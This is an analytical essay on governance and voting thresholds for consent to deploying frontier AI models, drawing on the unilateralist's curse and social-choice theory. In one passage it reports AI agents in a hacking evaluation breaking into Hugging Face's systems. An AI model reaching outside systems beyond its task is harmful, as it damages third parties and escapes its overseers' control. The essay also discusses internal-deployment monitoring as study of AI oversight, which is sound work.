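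**Deploying a model only internally to speed up AI research** looks discretionary by default. Waiting delays the research, but no outside threat grows in the meantime unless a rival is close behind. If the company says the model is for safety research, it could restrict the model to that use.

Internal use can nevertheless be the most dangerous of the four. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that once an AI fully automates AI research, its goals shape those of its successors, so checking a successor just before its public release may be too late. The post suggests that a company whose model can nearly automate AI research should release it publicly before using it for that research. It accepts that this would help competitors speed up their own AI research, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public deployment. The risk of checking too late is a strong reason to require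 consent for internal use, but a weaker one for releasing the model first, since the deciders could require outside testing without giving competitors access.

### Ways around the trigger

If a consent rule applies only to certain deployments, developers have a reason to keep theirs just outside it. The companies in the following cases weren't subject to a consent rule, so the cases show where such a rule would have gaps but don't prove that anyone exploited them.

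A developer can call its deployment a test or a preview. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can evaluate or develop it does not count as deploying it. Anthropic called Glasswing a "research preview", although partners were using the model to secure real products and would pay for it once their free credits ran out. The project began with about 50 partners, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more.

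Even a genuine test can harm outsiders. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that by July 31 the European Commission was in talks with both companies about hacking incidents involving their models. The AI Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a test that was meant to stay in the laboratory but reached outside systems.

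Whether a deployment needs consent should depend on how many outsiders can use the model, for how long, and which live systems it can reach, regardless of how the deployment is labelled. This would slow some genuine evaluations, including those that the deciders need before they can vote.

A developer can avoid any rule that applies only on release by keeping its model internal. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. Pistillo (2025) writes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

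The law covers internal use only in part. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also calls for them to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but it never defines "extensively", as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Pistillo argues that the EU's AI Act covers a system that a provider supplies for its own use in the Union, unless the provider developed and deployed it solely for scientific research, though he calls the question open. If he is right, a model that writes both research code and marketing copy would be covered, while one used only for AI research might not be.

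A consent rule could close this gap by treating internal use above a capability threshold as deployment. Regulators would then need inspectors or informants inside the companies, because Kwon and Casper find that internal systems produce none of the signals, such as user reports, that expose problems in public ones. Safeguards for internal use also require more computing and can delay training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company also paused some training for two weeks to secure its systems.

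Companies can avoid a consent requirement by splitting a deployment into steps that are each too minor to need approval. This is especially easy with internal systems, which companies can retrain and connect continuously without a formal release. Kwon and Casper note that under the EU's code of practice, the provider itself decides which changes are "material".

Suppose a rule requires new consent when a model's score on a danger test rises by five points. If the deciders compare each version with the one before, ten updates of two points each would add 20 points without a vote. They should instead compare each version with the last one they approved, which would bring the third update to a vote. SB 53 already treats computing power similarly, adding later fine-tuning to the original training run. The drawback is repeated testing, which could also delay updates that make a model safer.

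Axios reported that the US framework covers only closed models, so a developer could avoid its 30-day review by publishing a model's weights. A consent rule should require approval before weights are released. Researchers and small security teams that rely on open models would lose access to some of them, and attackers could still download those that foreign developers publish.

Moving abroad helps a developer avoid a consent rule only if the rule depends on where the company is based. The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever its headquarters are, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains. A developer can stay out of the market, but people there then lose the product and remain exposed to attacks that others carry out with it. Control over market access also gives a regulator little power over a model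 that a company uses only internally in another country.

Finally, a developer or government can claim an exception by declaring a threat. European police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority before they use live facial recognition in public places. In urgent cases they can start first, but must request approval within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. A later check like this discourages false claims, but it doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as cyberattacks.

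### Who decides whether the trigger is met

Whoever decides whether a deployment triggers the consent requirement can nullify the rule without changing its threshold. At present, the developer often makes that decision. In *After Mythos*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praises Anthropic's restraint over Mythos but warns policymakers not to assume that other developers will show the same restraint.

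OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the strengths and limits of self-assessment. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It tightened its monitoring before it was certain, as a cautious decider should. On September 1 it concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI had itself set the threshold, run the tests and judged whether the safeguards were sufficient.

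Under the US executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The director doesn't profit from a release, but the benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't check whether two similar models got the same treatment. The FRONTIER Act would instead use licensed verifiers, who must show that they are independent of the industry and can lose their licences for bad work, though the developer would still choose which one to hire. Sahoo and colleagues want the people most exposed to military and surveillance systems to have binding power over such decisions, but they admit that hostile interests could take control of a body with veto power.

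Bachmann and colleagues observe that settling whether a system has met its thresholds may take a collective decision. A consent rule has to handle that decision carefully, because requiring a supermajority for it makes release easier, while requiring one for approval makes release harder. In a 100-seat chamber that needs 60 votes to approve a release, 41 opponents can stop it. If the chamber also needs 60 votes to find that the rule applies, 41 supporters of the release can block that finding, and the release goes ahead even though the other 59 oppose it.

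It should therefore be easier to invoke the rule than to win approval under it. One way to do this is to let any of several independent bodies bring a deployment to a vote. If each of three bodies recognises 70 percent of dangerous deployments, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will catch about 97 percent of them. But if each also wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless deployments, about 27 percent of the harmless ones will face an unnecessary vote.

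## Why separate deciders deploy too often

Several AI companies may reach the same dangerous capability at about the same time, and each can decide alone whether to release it. Even if all of them are careful and want only what is best for everyone, the capability will tend to come out too soon, because it takes only one company to release it, and that will tend to be the most optimistic one.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, many people in mid-nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. Thomas Austin, a landowner, did so in 1859, expecting a few rabbits to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

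### The model

The argument assumes that all the parties want to serve the common good. Each one estimates the value of an action, and its error is independent of the others' errors. Each can act without the others' agreement, and does so if its own estimate is positive. The action has the same value whoever takes it. The unilateralist's curse is worst when nobody can undo the action, but it persists in a milder form when somebody can.

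Let V be the true value of a release, which is negative if the release is harmful. Each party's estimate is V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. A party wrongly approves a harmful release when its error is larger than −V, which has probability p = 1 − F(−V). With N parties, the probability that at least one makes this mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, a single party acts wrongly about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50 percent with four parties and about 58 percent with five.

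In this model, the highest estimate in a group tends to be too high, even though nobody is selfish or biased and the average estimate is accurate. The error grows with the size of the group. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item wins it and often pays too much.

### Five developers and five veto holders

Suppose each of five developers independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmful release safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If they held a majority vote and followed the result, at least three would have to make the same mistake. The chance of that is about 0.9 percent.

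If each of five veto holders independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good release, a unanimity rule blocks that release about 41 percent of the time.

| Rule for the five parties | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that nobody makes a good release |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

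Bostrom and colleagues count this mirror case as part of the curse. They illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to free the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. A modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many vetoes reflect national interests, but some may come from honest disagreement about the common good.

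Under unanimity, whether a project goes ahead depends on the most reluctant party rather than the most optimistic one. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) models a proposer who needs several parties to agree to a project. In the model, the proposer only has to persuade the most reluctant party, because if that party accepts, the others will too.

The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to pool judgments, but it doesn't by itself justify vetoes. Whether vetoes or a high threshold are justified still depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, as in Sah and Stiglitz's model.

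### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the *principle of conformity* as a remedy. Under this principle, people acting for the common good should become less likely to act alone, or to block alone, until the group is no longer biased toward acting or blocking. They describe three ways to do this.

The parties can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign on behalf of possibly conscious AI systems, gives an example with ten organisations. If each has a 10 percent error rate, the chance that all ten avoid a mistake is about 35 percent. If checking each other's work cut the error rate to 3 percent, the chance would rise to about 74 percent. But AI companies may not want to show rivals their test results, and some results, such as a new hacking method, are dangerous to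 share. People can also disagree after seeing the same evidence.

A party can correct its own estimate of a deployment's value by assuming that it is the most optimistic member of the group. Experienced bidders similarly bid less than they think an item is worth. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a party deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two parties, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above 1. To make this correction, a party needs a rough idea of how many others could act.

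Finally, a party can defer to the group in what it does while keeping its own opinion. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would remove the group's bias. In the five-developer example, it would cut the risk of a harmful release from 41 percent to 10 percent. More practically, parties can follow existing laws and institutions or hold a majority vote among those able to act. If they can't communicate, each can act only if such a vote would probably pass. A consent rule makes this kind of deference a legal duty. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

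Developers can also make deployment less all-or-nothing by releasing in stages. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that decides how long defenders should have a new model before attackers get it. Attackers only need a working exploit, while defenders have to find a flaw, build, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides the model at once therefore preserves the attackers' advantage, and giving defenders early access reduces it.

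That model has only one lab, which controls what both sides can use. With several labs, the defenders' head start ends when the first lab releases a similar AI model to everyone. Even if all the labs prefer a staged release, the curse can still apply when each decides how long the first stage should last.

### Do rational parties already correct for it?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the model's parties are not fully rational, because they ignore what they could infer from the others' inaction. A developer's decision matters only if no one else releases. Suppose there are five developers, safe and harmful releases are equally common, each developer judges correctly 90 percent of the time, and the other four follow their own judgment. If all four hold back and the fifth thinks the release is safe, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is harmful.

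But if every developer reasoned this way, none would ever release, and no one could learn anything from their silence about what they believed. Each would then have reason to trust its own judgment again. In the essay's stable outcome, an optimistic party acts only some of the time. For the five developers, this is about half the time if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A harmful release would then go ahead about 23 percent of the time, down from 41, and a good release would be missed about 5 percent of the time. Rational caution therefore roughly halves the rate of harmful releases, but a majority vote is still far better at avoiding both kinds of mistake.

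*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants usually acted alone too often, because they went ahead when an action looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. Fear of being solely responsible for a bad outcome reduced this tendency when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

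One of the experiments was a game in which a group won a prize for opening the right one of two boxes. The group opened box A unless at least one member insisted on box B, and each member had a private hint of known reliability. Baldava's *Unilateralist* simulates this game with formulas fitted to the experimental data. When the prize is one cent, simulated players insist on box B once they are about 76 percent confident that it is the right box if the group has five members, and about 77 percent if it has fifty. The best threshold is about 83 percent for a group of five and 97 percent for a group of fifty. When the prize is a dollar, players' thresholds are about four percentage points higher.

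In a group of five playing for a dollar, the average player was nearly cautious enough. This is mildly encouraging for frontier AI, where only a few companies can act and the stakes are high. But individuals vary widely, and the least cautious one can decide for the group. A company may also earn billions by moving first, an incentive the players didn't have.

### When the dissenter is right

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually done more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped others escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, a pioneer of hand-washing in hospitals. Loyalty, punishment and the fear of losing funding discourage people from acting alone, so a principle of conformity would add to a pressure that is already too strong.

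Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that most colleagues of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have voted against the leak if they had the same access. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), calls it "embarrassing" that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggest that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. The curse may also have usefully offset too much deference in the past. If people still defer too much, removing only the curse could make things worse.

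The objection is strongest against rules that restrict speech. Galileo and Ellsberg published claims that other people could check and dispute, whereas a high-risk deployment can hurt people before the dispute is settled. A consent rule can require agreement for deployments and still protect an employee who reveals that a model is dangerous. But it will sometimes stop a developer who is the only one who is right.

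Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often manage the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for small risks of extreme harm, in under-regulated areas, and with new technologies. He put future AI in all three groups. Governments have since begun to review some models, so AI is more regulated than it was in 2016. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no later trial to catch a mistake before it reaches the public.

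### Which premises hold for AI developers

The premise that any one party can deploy a model on its own mostly holds, at least among companies with similar capabilities. Once one company releases a model's weights, the others can't undo it, and even withdrawing a closed model doesn't reverse attacks already carried out with it.

Developers' errors are only partly independent, because developers who use the same benchmarks or outside testers will tend to make the same mistakes. If all five relied entirely on one test with a 10 percent error rate, the chance of a harmful release would be 10 percent whether they acted separately, voted or needed unanimity. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also reduce the benefit of pooling judgments under a consent rule.

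Who releases a model also matters, because some developers have better safeguards than others. This can make the unilateralist's curse worse, since a developer that judges risk carelessly may also build safeguards carelessly.

The weakest premise is that the deciders share a goal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that AI's power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), which summarised that reporting, staff also accused management of putting the technology race above safety. If they are right, better information would not be enough, because a company can understand a risk and still take it to win the race.

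*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to build AI that can do all human mental work, where the first to succeed gets almost the whole prize. A catastrophe would do both the same amount of harm, D, whoever caused it. In simplified form, if the prize is W and the chance of catastrophe is q, the winner expects W − qD and the loser expects −qD. The difference is W, however large D is, so fear of catastrophe doesn't slow either rival, and both may deploy even when they expect to lose by it.

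The result depends on the catastrophe being just as likely if one rival waits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead compares racing with pausing and finds that both sides can rationally choose to pause if a catastrophe would be bad enough. The two models differ mainly in whether restraint by one side makes everyone safer. A consent rule that bound both sides would make it more likely that restraint makes everyone safer.

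Conflicting interests strengthen the case for a binding rule, but they also make developers less suitable as voters. A developer might approve a rival's risky release in return for the same favour, or block a safe one to keep its own lead.

### A rule that binds only some developers

Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a project to cool the climate. Four agree to follow a majority vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. National laws have the same weakness, because the country that has the highest opinion of a project is the most likely to allow it.

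In the five-developer example, suppose a consent rule binds three developers and leaves two free. The chance that at least one of the free developers makes a harmful release is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. That is less than half of the original 41 percent, but no threshold for the other three can bring the overall chance below 19 percent. The rule also can't prevent a false approval by a free developer that cares less about safety than the bound ones.

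*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects researching artificial general intelligence across 37 countries, including several projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects are probably far from the frontier, so a rule that binds the leading companies can still delay a dangerous capability until others catch up. If catching up takes only months, as Saxe's account of open-weight models suggests, the rule gives defenders those months to prepare but can't keep the capability out of use for long.

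## How high the threshold should be

In economic and political theories of voting, how many people should have to agree before a group acts depends mainly on what their votes express. If people vote according to their own interests, a severe risk calls for a very high threshold, however large the group is. Slightly more than half may be enough in a large group if the votes are judgments about a fact, such as whether a release is safe. None of these theories concerns AI, so applying them to a release requires extra assumptions.

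### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine a self-interested person choosing a voting rule for a group without knowing what the group will later vote on. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, that person weighs two costs.

*External costs* are the harm a member expects from others' decisions. They are highest when any single member can act for the whole group. They fall as the threshold rises and reach zero at unanimity, because each member can then block anything harmful. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the threshold. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

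Decision costs rise steeply near unanimity. If 60 of 100 members must agree and one of them demands too much, the others can seek another member's vote instead. If all 100 must agree, the others need every member's consent, and the most stubborn can hold out for the biggest reward. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, treats these costs as the only rational economic reason to accept less than unanimity.

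A simple example shows how the two costs interact. Suppose that at a threshold share s, external costs are H(1 − s) and decision costs are c × s/(1 − s), which become infinite at unanimity. The sum is smallest at

s = 1 − √(c/H).

If H is 16 times c, the best threshold is 75 percent. Buchanan and Tullock count failure to reach agreement as a decision cost, so the damage a growing threat does when no agreement is reached raises c. If c becomes four times as large and H stays the same, the best threshold falls to 50 percent. The formulas are invented, but they show why a responsive deployment should face a lower threshold than an equally dangerous discretionary one.

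Buchanan and Tullock likewise expect a rational person to want different thresholds for different decisions. That person would want near-unanimity for decisions that could destroy someone's property. Their example is towns where a landowner may need nearly all the neighbours to agree before changing the permitted use of a plot. A lower threshold is enough for ordinary services such as policing or mosquito control. They see nothing special about simple majority, because neither cost changes abruptly between 49 and 51 percent.

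They also show why letting any one member act for everyone works so badly. If each resident could order road repairs at the town's expense, everyone would have their own street repaired and the town would spend far too much on roads. Even letting a single commissioner make all the decisions would cost the average taxpayer less. AI developers are in a similar position when each can release a dangerous model and the public bears most of the harm.

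A badly chosen threshold can still be worse than no collective decision. If it is too low, people may lose more from being outvoted than they would if private companies decided. If it is too high, haggling and delay may do more harm than the rule prevents.

The theory works best when people don't know which side of future votes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock accept that it has little relevance to a society divided into permanent camps, one of which already dominates. AI companies are a problem for the theory too, because they already know they will be asking for approval.

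Nguyen (2024) points out in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* that Buchanan and Tullock tacitly assume a bowl-shaped curve of total costs. Without that shape, a single best threshold between the extremes isn't guaranteed. In their own sketch for property rights, external costs stay high until the threshold is close to unanimity, then drop sharply. A dangerous release could follow the same pattern if only a near-veto would protect the few people at greatest risk. Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 percent would then add delay while protecting almost nobody, and the best rule could be at either end of the range.

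### When both errors cost the same

Unanimity protects people from unwanted action, but they can also lose when the group refuses to act. The political scientist Douglas Rae counted both kinds of loss by asking how often a typical committee member would oppose a motion that passes or support one that fails. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's result that simple majority makes these outcomes least likely. The proof assumes that nobody knows what members will want in future and that they vote independently.

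In a committee of five whose members are each as likely to vote yes as no, a member is on the losing side about 31 percent of the time with a threshold of three votes, 38 percent with four, and 47 percent with unanimity. Members whose votes don't change the result still get their way half the time by luck, so the rule that puts members on the losing side least often is the one that gives each member the greatest chance of casting the deciding vote. With a threshold of three, a member decides the result when the other four split evenly, which is their most common split.

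A simple majority is no longer the best threshold if unwanted releases and unwanted refusals cause unequal losses. Suppose each objector loses three times as much from an unwanted release as each supporter loses from an unwanted refusal. In a group of 100, the total losses are equal when 75 people support the release and 25 oppose it, so approval does more good than harm only if more than three quarters are in favour. In general, the best threshold is each objector's loss divided by the sum of that loss and each supporter's loss.

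### When one country can act for everyone

The economist Martin Weitzman reached the same ratio in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), for a choice about how much of a technology to use. He considers solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. He cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year, which even a medium-sized economy could afford. Because other countries would find it hard to reverse the cooling, the country that wanted the most cooling would decide for everyone.

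This differs from the unilateralist's curse because nobody has to be mistaken. A country threatened by drought and a country with a mild climate may agree on all the facts and want different amounts of cooling. Likewise, a security company may want an AI model widely available while a hospital with old software doesn't.

In Weitzman's model, each person has a preferred level of the technology. The person loses λ for every unit above that level and 1 − λ for every unit below it. If λ is above one half, too much is worse than too little. The best level minimizes the sum of everyone's losses.

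To find it, start at some level and let F be the share of people who want that level or less. A small increase costs each of them λ and benefits each of the others by 1 − λ. The increase is therefore worthwhile as long as

(1 − F)(1 − λ) > F × λ,

which simplifies to F < 1 − λ. The level should rise until a share 1 − λ of the population wants no more.

Voting can reach this level if an increase requires a share λ of the votes and a decrease requires only 1 − λ. When the level is too low, more than λ of the voters want to raise it and can do so, and when it is too high, more than 1 − λ want to lower it and can do so. If too much is three times as bad as too little, λ is three quarters, so it takes three quarters of the votes to expand and one quarter to cut back. If the two are equally bad, both thresholds are one half and the vote settles on the median voter's preferred level.

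Suppose 100 voters are deciding how many organisations should have a model like Mythos Preview. Twenty voters want none, 10 want 50, 30 want 200 and 40 want 1,000. If any voter could act alone, 1,000 organisations would get it. A simple majority would settle on 200. Under Weitzman's rule with a loss ratio of three to one, the result would be 50. Eighty voters support going from none to 50, which is enough, but only 70 support going further. Only 20 want to go back to none, which is too few.

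The lower threshold for cutting back is essential to the rule. Suppose 200 organisations already had the model, and changing that number in either direction took three quarters of the votes. Only 30 voters would want a cut, so all 200 would keep the model. Under Weitzman's rule those 30 votes are enough, and the number falls to 50 whatever the starting number. A supermajority rule that covers only the initial release leaves out this half of his proposal.

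Governments could apply the other half to closed models but not to published weights, so a vote on publishing weights has to be right the first time. This also makes waiting for better evidence more valuable.

The theorem requires losses to rise in a straight line and everyone to have the same λ. Weitzman calls this "a very strong assumption" and can justify it only by the simplicity of the result. With AI, going from 200 users to 1,000 might add little risk if the new users are hospitals, or a great deal if one of them leaks the model. People also differ in how much an attack would hurt them, but the theorem allows them to differ only in how much of the technology they want.

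He picked the three-to-one ratio "somewhat arbitrarily". A more cautious person might choose a threshold of four fifths, and a less cautious one two thirds. He would like countries to agree on the threshold at a convention well before the threat arrives, when they can't yet tell which side they will be on. He also accepts that in some scenarios too little geoengineering could be worse than too much, which would make the best threshold for expansion below half.

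Weitzman has no good answer to why a country would agree to be bound by such votes, and he notes that there are very few precedents. He thinks an agreement might be slightly easier to reach than one on cutting emissions, because countries wouldn't first have to argue about who pays. That advantage applies only partly to AI, because a refusal could cost the developer a large part of its revenue.

### Votes as judgments about a fact

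Now suppose that all the voters want to release a model if it is safe and hold it back if it isn't, and that they differ only in what they believe. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) gives the best way to combine their judgments.

In the simplest case, every voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and their errors are unrelated. A yes vote is then p/(1 − p) times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. A no vote is evidence of the same strength in the other direction, so one yes and one no cancel out. If k of n voters say yes, what remains is the margin between the two sides, 2k − n. Together the votes multiply the odds that the model is safe by

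(p/(1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ.

Approval is the better choice when this number is larger than R. Here R is the loss from a false approval divided by the loss from a false refusal, multiplied by the odds of danger before anyone votes. Taking logarithms gives the number of yes votes required:

k > n/2 + ln(R) / (2 ln(p/(1 − p))).

Suppose each voter is right 70 percent of the time, the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and a false approval is 20 times as bad as a false refusal. Approval should then require about 1.8 votes more than half. A panel of nine needs more than 6.3 yes votes, so 7 must agree. A body of 101 needs more than 52.3, so 53 is enough. The required share drops from 78 percent to 52 percent, although only the number of voters has changed.

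Larger bodies also make far fewer mistakes in this model. The panel of nine would approve 0.4 percent of dangerous AI models but would refuse 54 percent of safe ones. The body of 101 would make either mistake less than once in 10,000 votes.

A panel can also be too small for even a unanimous yes vote to justify deployment. With the same numbers, three yes votes out of three raise the odds of safety to about 13 to 1, short of the required 20 to 1. The Pentagon requires three officials to agree before it fields most autonomous weapons. Three would be too few if the officials were as accurate as the reviewers in this example and the stakes were the same.

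The required number also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only about one model in 21 is dangerous, the odds of danger are 1 to 20, R falls to 1, and a simple majority is best even though a false approval is still 20 times as bad. Someone who wants a high threshold therefore has to show both that releasing a dangerous model would be very harmful and that such models aren't very rare.

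| Accuracy of each voter | Yes votes needed out of 9 | Yes votes needed out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 6 | 52 |
| 70 percent | 7 | 53 |
| 60 percent | 9 | 55 |
| 55 percent | No vote is enough | 58 |

*Loss ratio of 20, with safety and danger equally likely beforehand.*

Voters who are better judges should have more heavily weighted votes. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which Shapley and Grofman also derive for independent voters in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* (1984). A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time gets about 2.6 times the weight of one who is right 70 percent of the time, enough to outvote two of them. In *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984), Nitzan and Paroush relate common supermajority rules to the voters' ability, the size of the body and its initial bias toward the status quo. Ben-Yashar and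 Nitzan generalized these results in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997).

### Why a fixed share can fail

List (2004) shows in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that, under this model, a vote of 507 to 493 is better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because the margin is 14 in the large body and 12 in the small one. Most people would trust the unanimous dozen more, probably in part because they doubt that a thousand people make unrelated errors. If the errors are shared, the large body's advantage shrinks or disappears.

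If votes are judgments about whether a model is safe, a fixed share such as three quarters is the wrong measure to write into law. With voters who are right 70 percent of the time, a body of nine would approve a safe model 46 percent of the time under a three-quarters rule. A body of 101 would approve it 15 percent of the time, and a body of 1,001 less than 0.1 percent. In a large body, the yes share for a safe model will almost always be close to 70 percent, so it hardly ever reaches 75. List proves that, in general, if the required share is fixed above the voters' accuracy, a large enough body will refuse nearly everything, including what is safe.

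This would be a serious problem for a consent rule that relied on a large assembly to judge technical safety. If approval required a fixed, high share of votes, adding members would make the assembly more likely to refuse safe systems, even though a larger group usually seems more reliable.

List also shows when the share of yes votes matters. The simple formula assumes that voters are as good at recognising safe models as dangerous ones. Suppose instead that reviewers approve 90 percent of safe models but also 40 percent of dangerous ones. A no vote is then much stronger evidence than a yes vote. With a loss ratio of 20 and even odds beforehand, his formula implies that approval should require 8 of 9 votes, or 71 of 101. The required share never falls below about 69 percent, however large the body.

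That case may be realistic for AI. A reviewer who runs a set of tests and finds nothing will tend to approve, even if the tests don't cover the danger. The threshold for such reviewers should stay high in a large body too. List adds in *What is special about the proportion?* that the share can also matter if voters' accuracy depends on how many there are. For example, members of a large body might study the evidence less carefully because each vote counts for less.

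The formula also assumes that people vote for what they believe. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) found that under a supermajority rule, voting this way is rational only if the threshold is already the best one.

### Which model fits an AI release

When votes are judgments, the required share falls as the body grows, because each vote is evidence about the same question. Once there is enough evidence that a model is safe, the remaining no votes are probably mistakes. When votes express interests, objectors aren't mistaken, because they do expect to be worse off. Enlarging the body while keeping the same split of votes then increases the total harm and the total benefit by the same factor.

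| Loss from a wrong approval compared with a wrong refusal | Share needed if votes express interests | If votes are judgments, out of 9 | If votes are judgments, out of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third as large | 25% | 4 | 50 |
| Equal | 50% | 5 | 51 |
| 3 times as large | 75% | 6 | 52 |
| 20 times as large | 95% | 7 | 53 |
| 100 times as large | 99% | 8 | 54 |

*The judgment columns assume 70 percent accuracy and even odds of danger beforehand.*

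An AI release raises questions of both fact and judgment. Whether Astra could break into a hardened network was a question of fact, and people with very different interests had reason to want the right answer. But a test can't settle how much risk to accept or who should bear it. A bank that would be attacked and a developer that would profit can accept the same test results and still vote differently.

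The judgment model therefore fits a technical panel best, and Weitzman's fits a legislature or a vote among stakeholders. A panel of nine reviewers could reasonably require seven votes to find an AI system's safeguards adequate, while a panel of 101 would need a much smaller share of its votes. A legislature deciding whether to accept the remaining risk should not lower its threshold merely because it has more members. If 48 of 101 legislators object because a release would endanger their constituents, the fact that the other 53 outvoted them doesn't show that the objection is wrong.

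Separating the two decisions would help only partly, because a technical panel can't use the formula without a loss ratio, and choosing that ratio is a political decision. Nobody has measured the ratio for an AI release.

In both models the threshold should be lower for a responsive deployment. If wrongly refusing does three times as much harm as wrongly approving, one quarter of the votes is enough in Weitzman's model, and 4 of 9 in the judgment model. Any supermajority requirement would then be too strict, which is a problem for proposals that apply one high threshold to every high-risk deployment. But letting a quarter of voters impose a release on the others would be hard to defend if some of the others stood to lose far more than average, a possibility the theorem excludes. A simple majority may therefore be a sensible lower limit.

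A fixed high share can also serve purposes that neither model includes. List mentions protecting minorities and making a decision legitimate by showing that a large proportion of people endorse it. These are good reasons for a supermajority in a legislature, but a country that adopts one for these reasons should expect to refuse some deployments that would have done more good than harm.

### Choosing among several versions

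So far the deciders have chosen between yes and no, or between larger and smaller amounts. Real proposals differ in several ways at once, such as who gets access, how long outside testers have, and whether the developer must log every use. Majorities can then prefer proposal A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose a chamber of three equal groups is choosing among three packages: release to vetted defenders, general release with strict filters, and general release after six months of testing. The first group prefers them in that order. The second puts filters first, testing second and defenders last. The third puts testing first, defenders second and filters last. Two thirds of the chamber then prefer defenders to filters, two thirds prefer filters to testing, and two thirds prefer testing to defenders. Whichever package is in place, a two-thirds majority wants to replace it.

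A threshold above two thirds would stop the cycle in this example, but more issues can require higher thresholds. Greenberg showed in 1979 that with n separate issues, only a threshold of at least n/(n + 1) guarantees that some package can survive every challenge (described in Crès and Ünver, 2005, *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*). The minimum is two thirds for two issues, three quarters for three and about 91 percent for ten.

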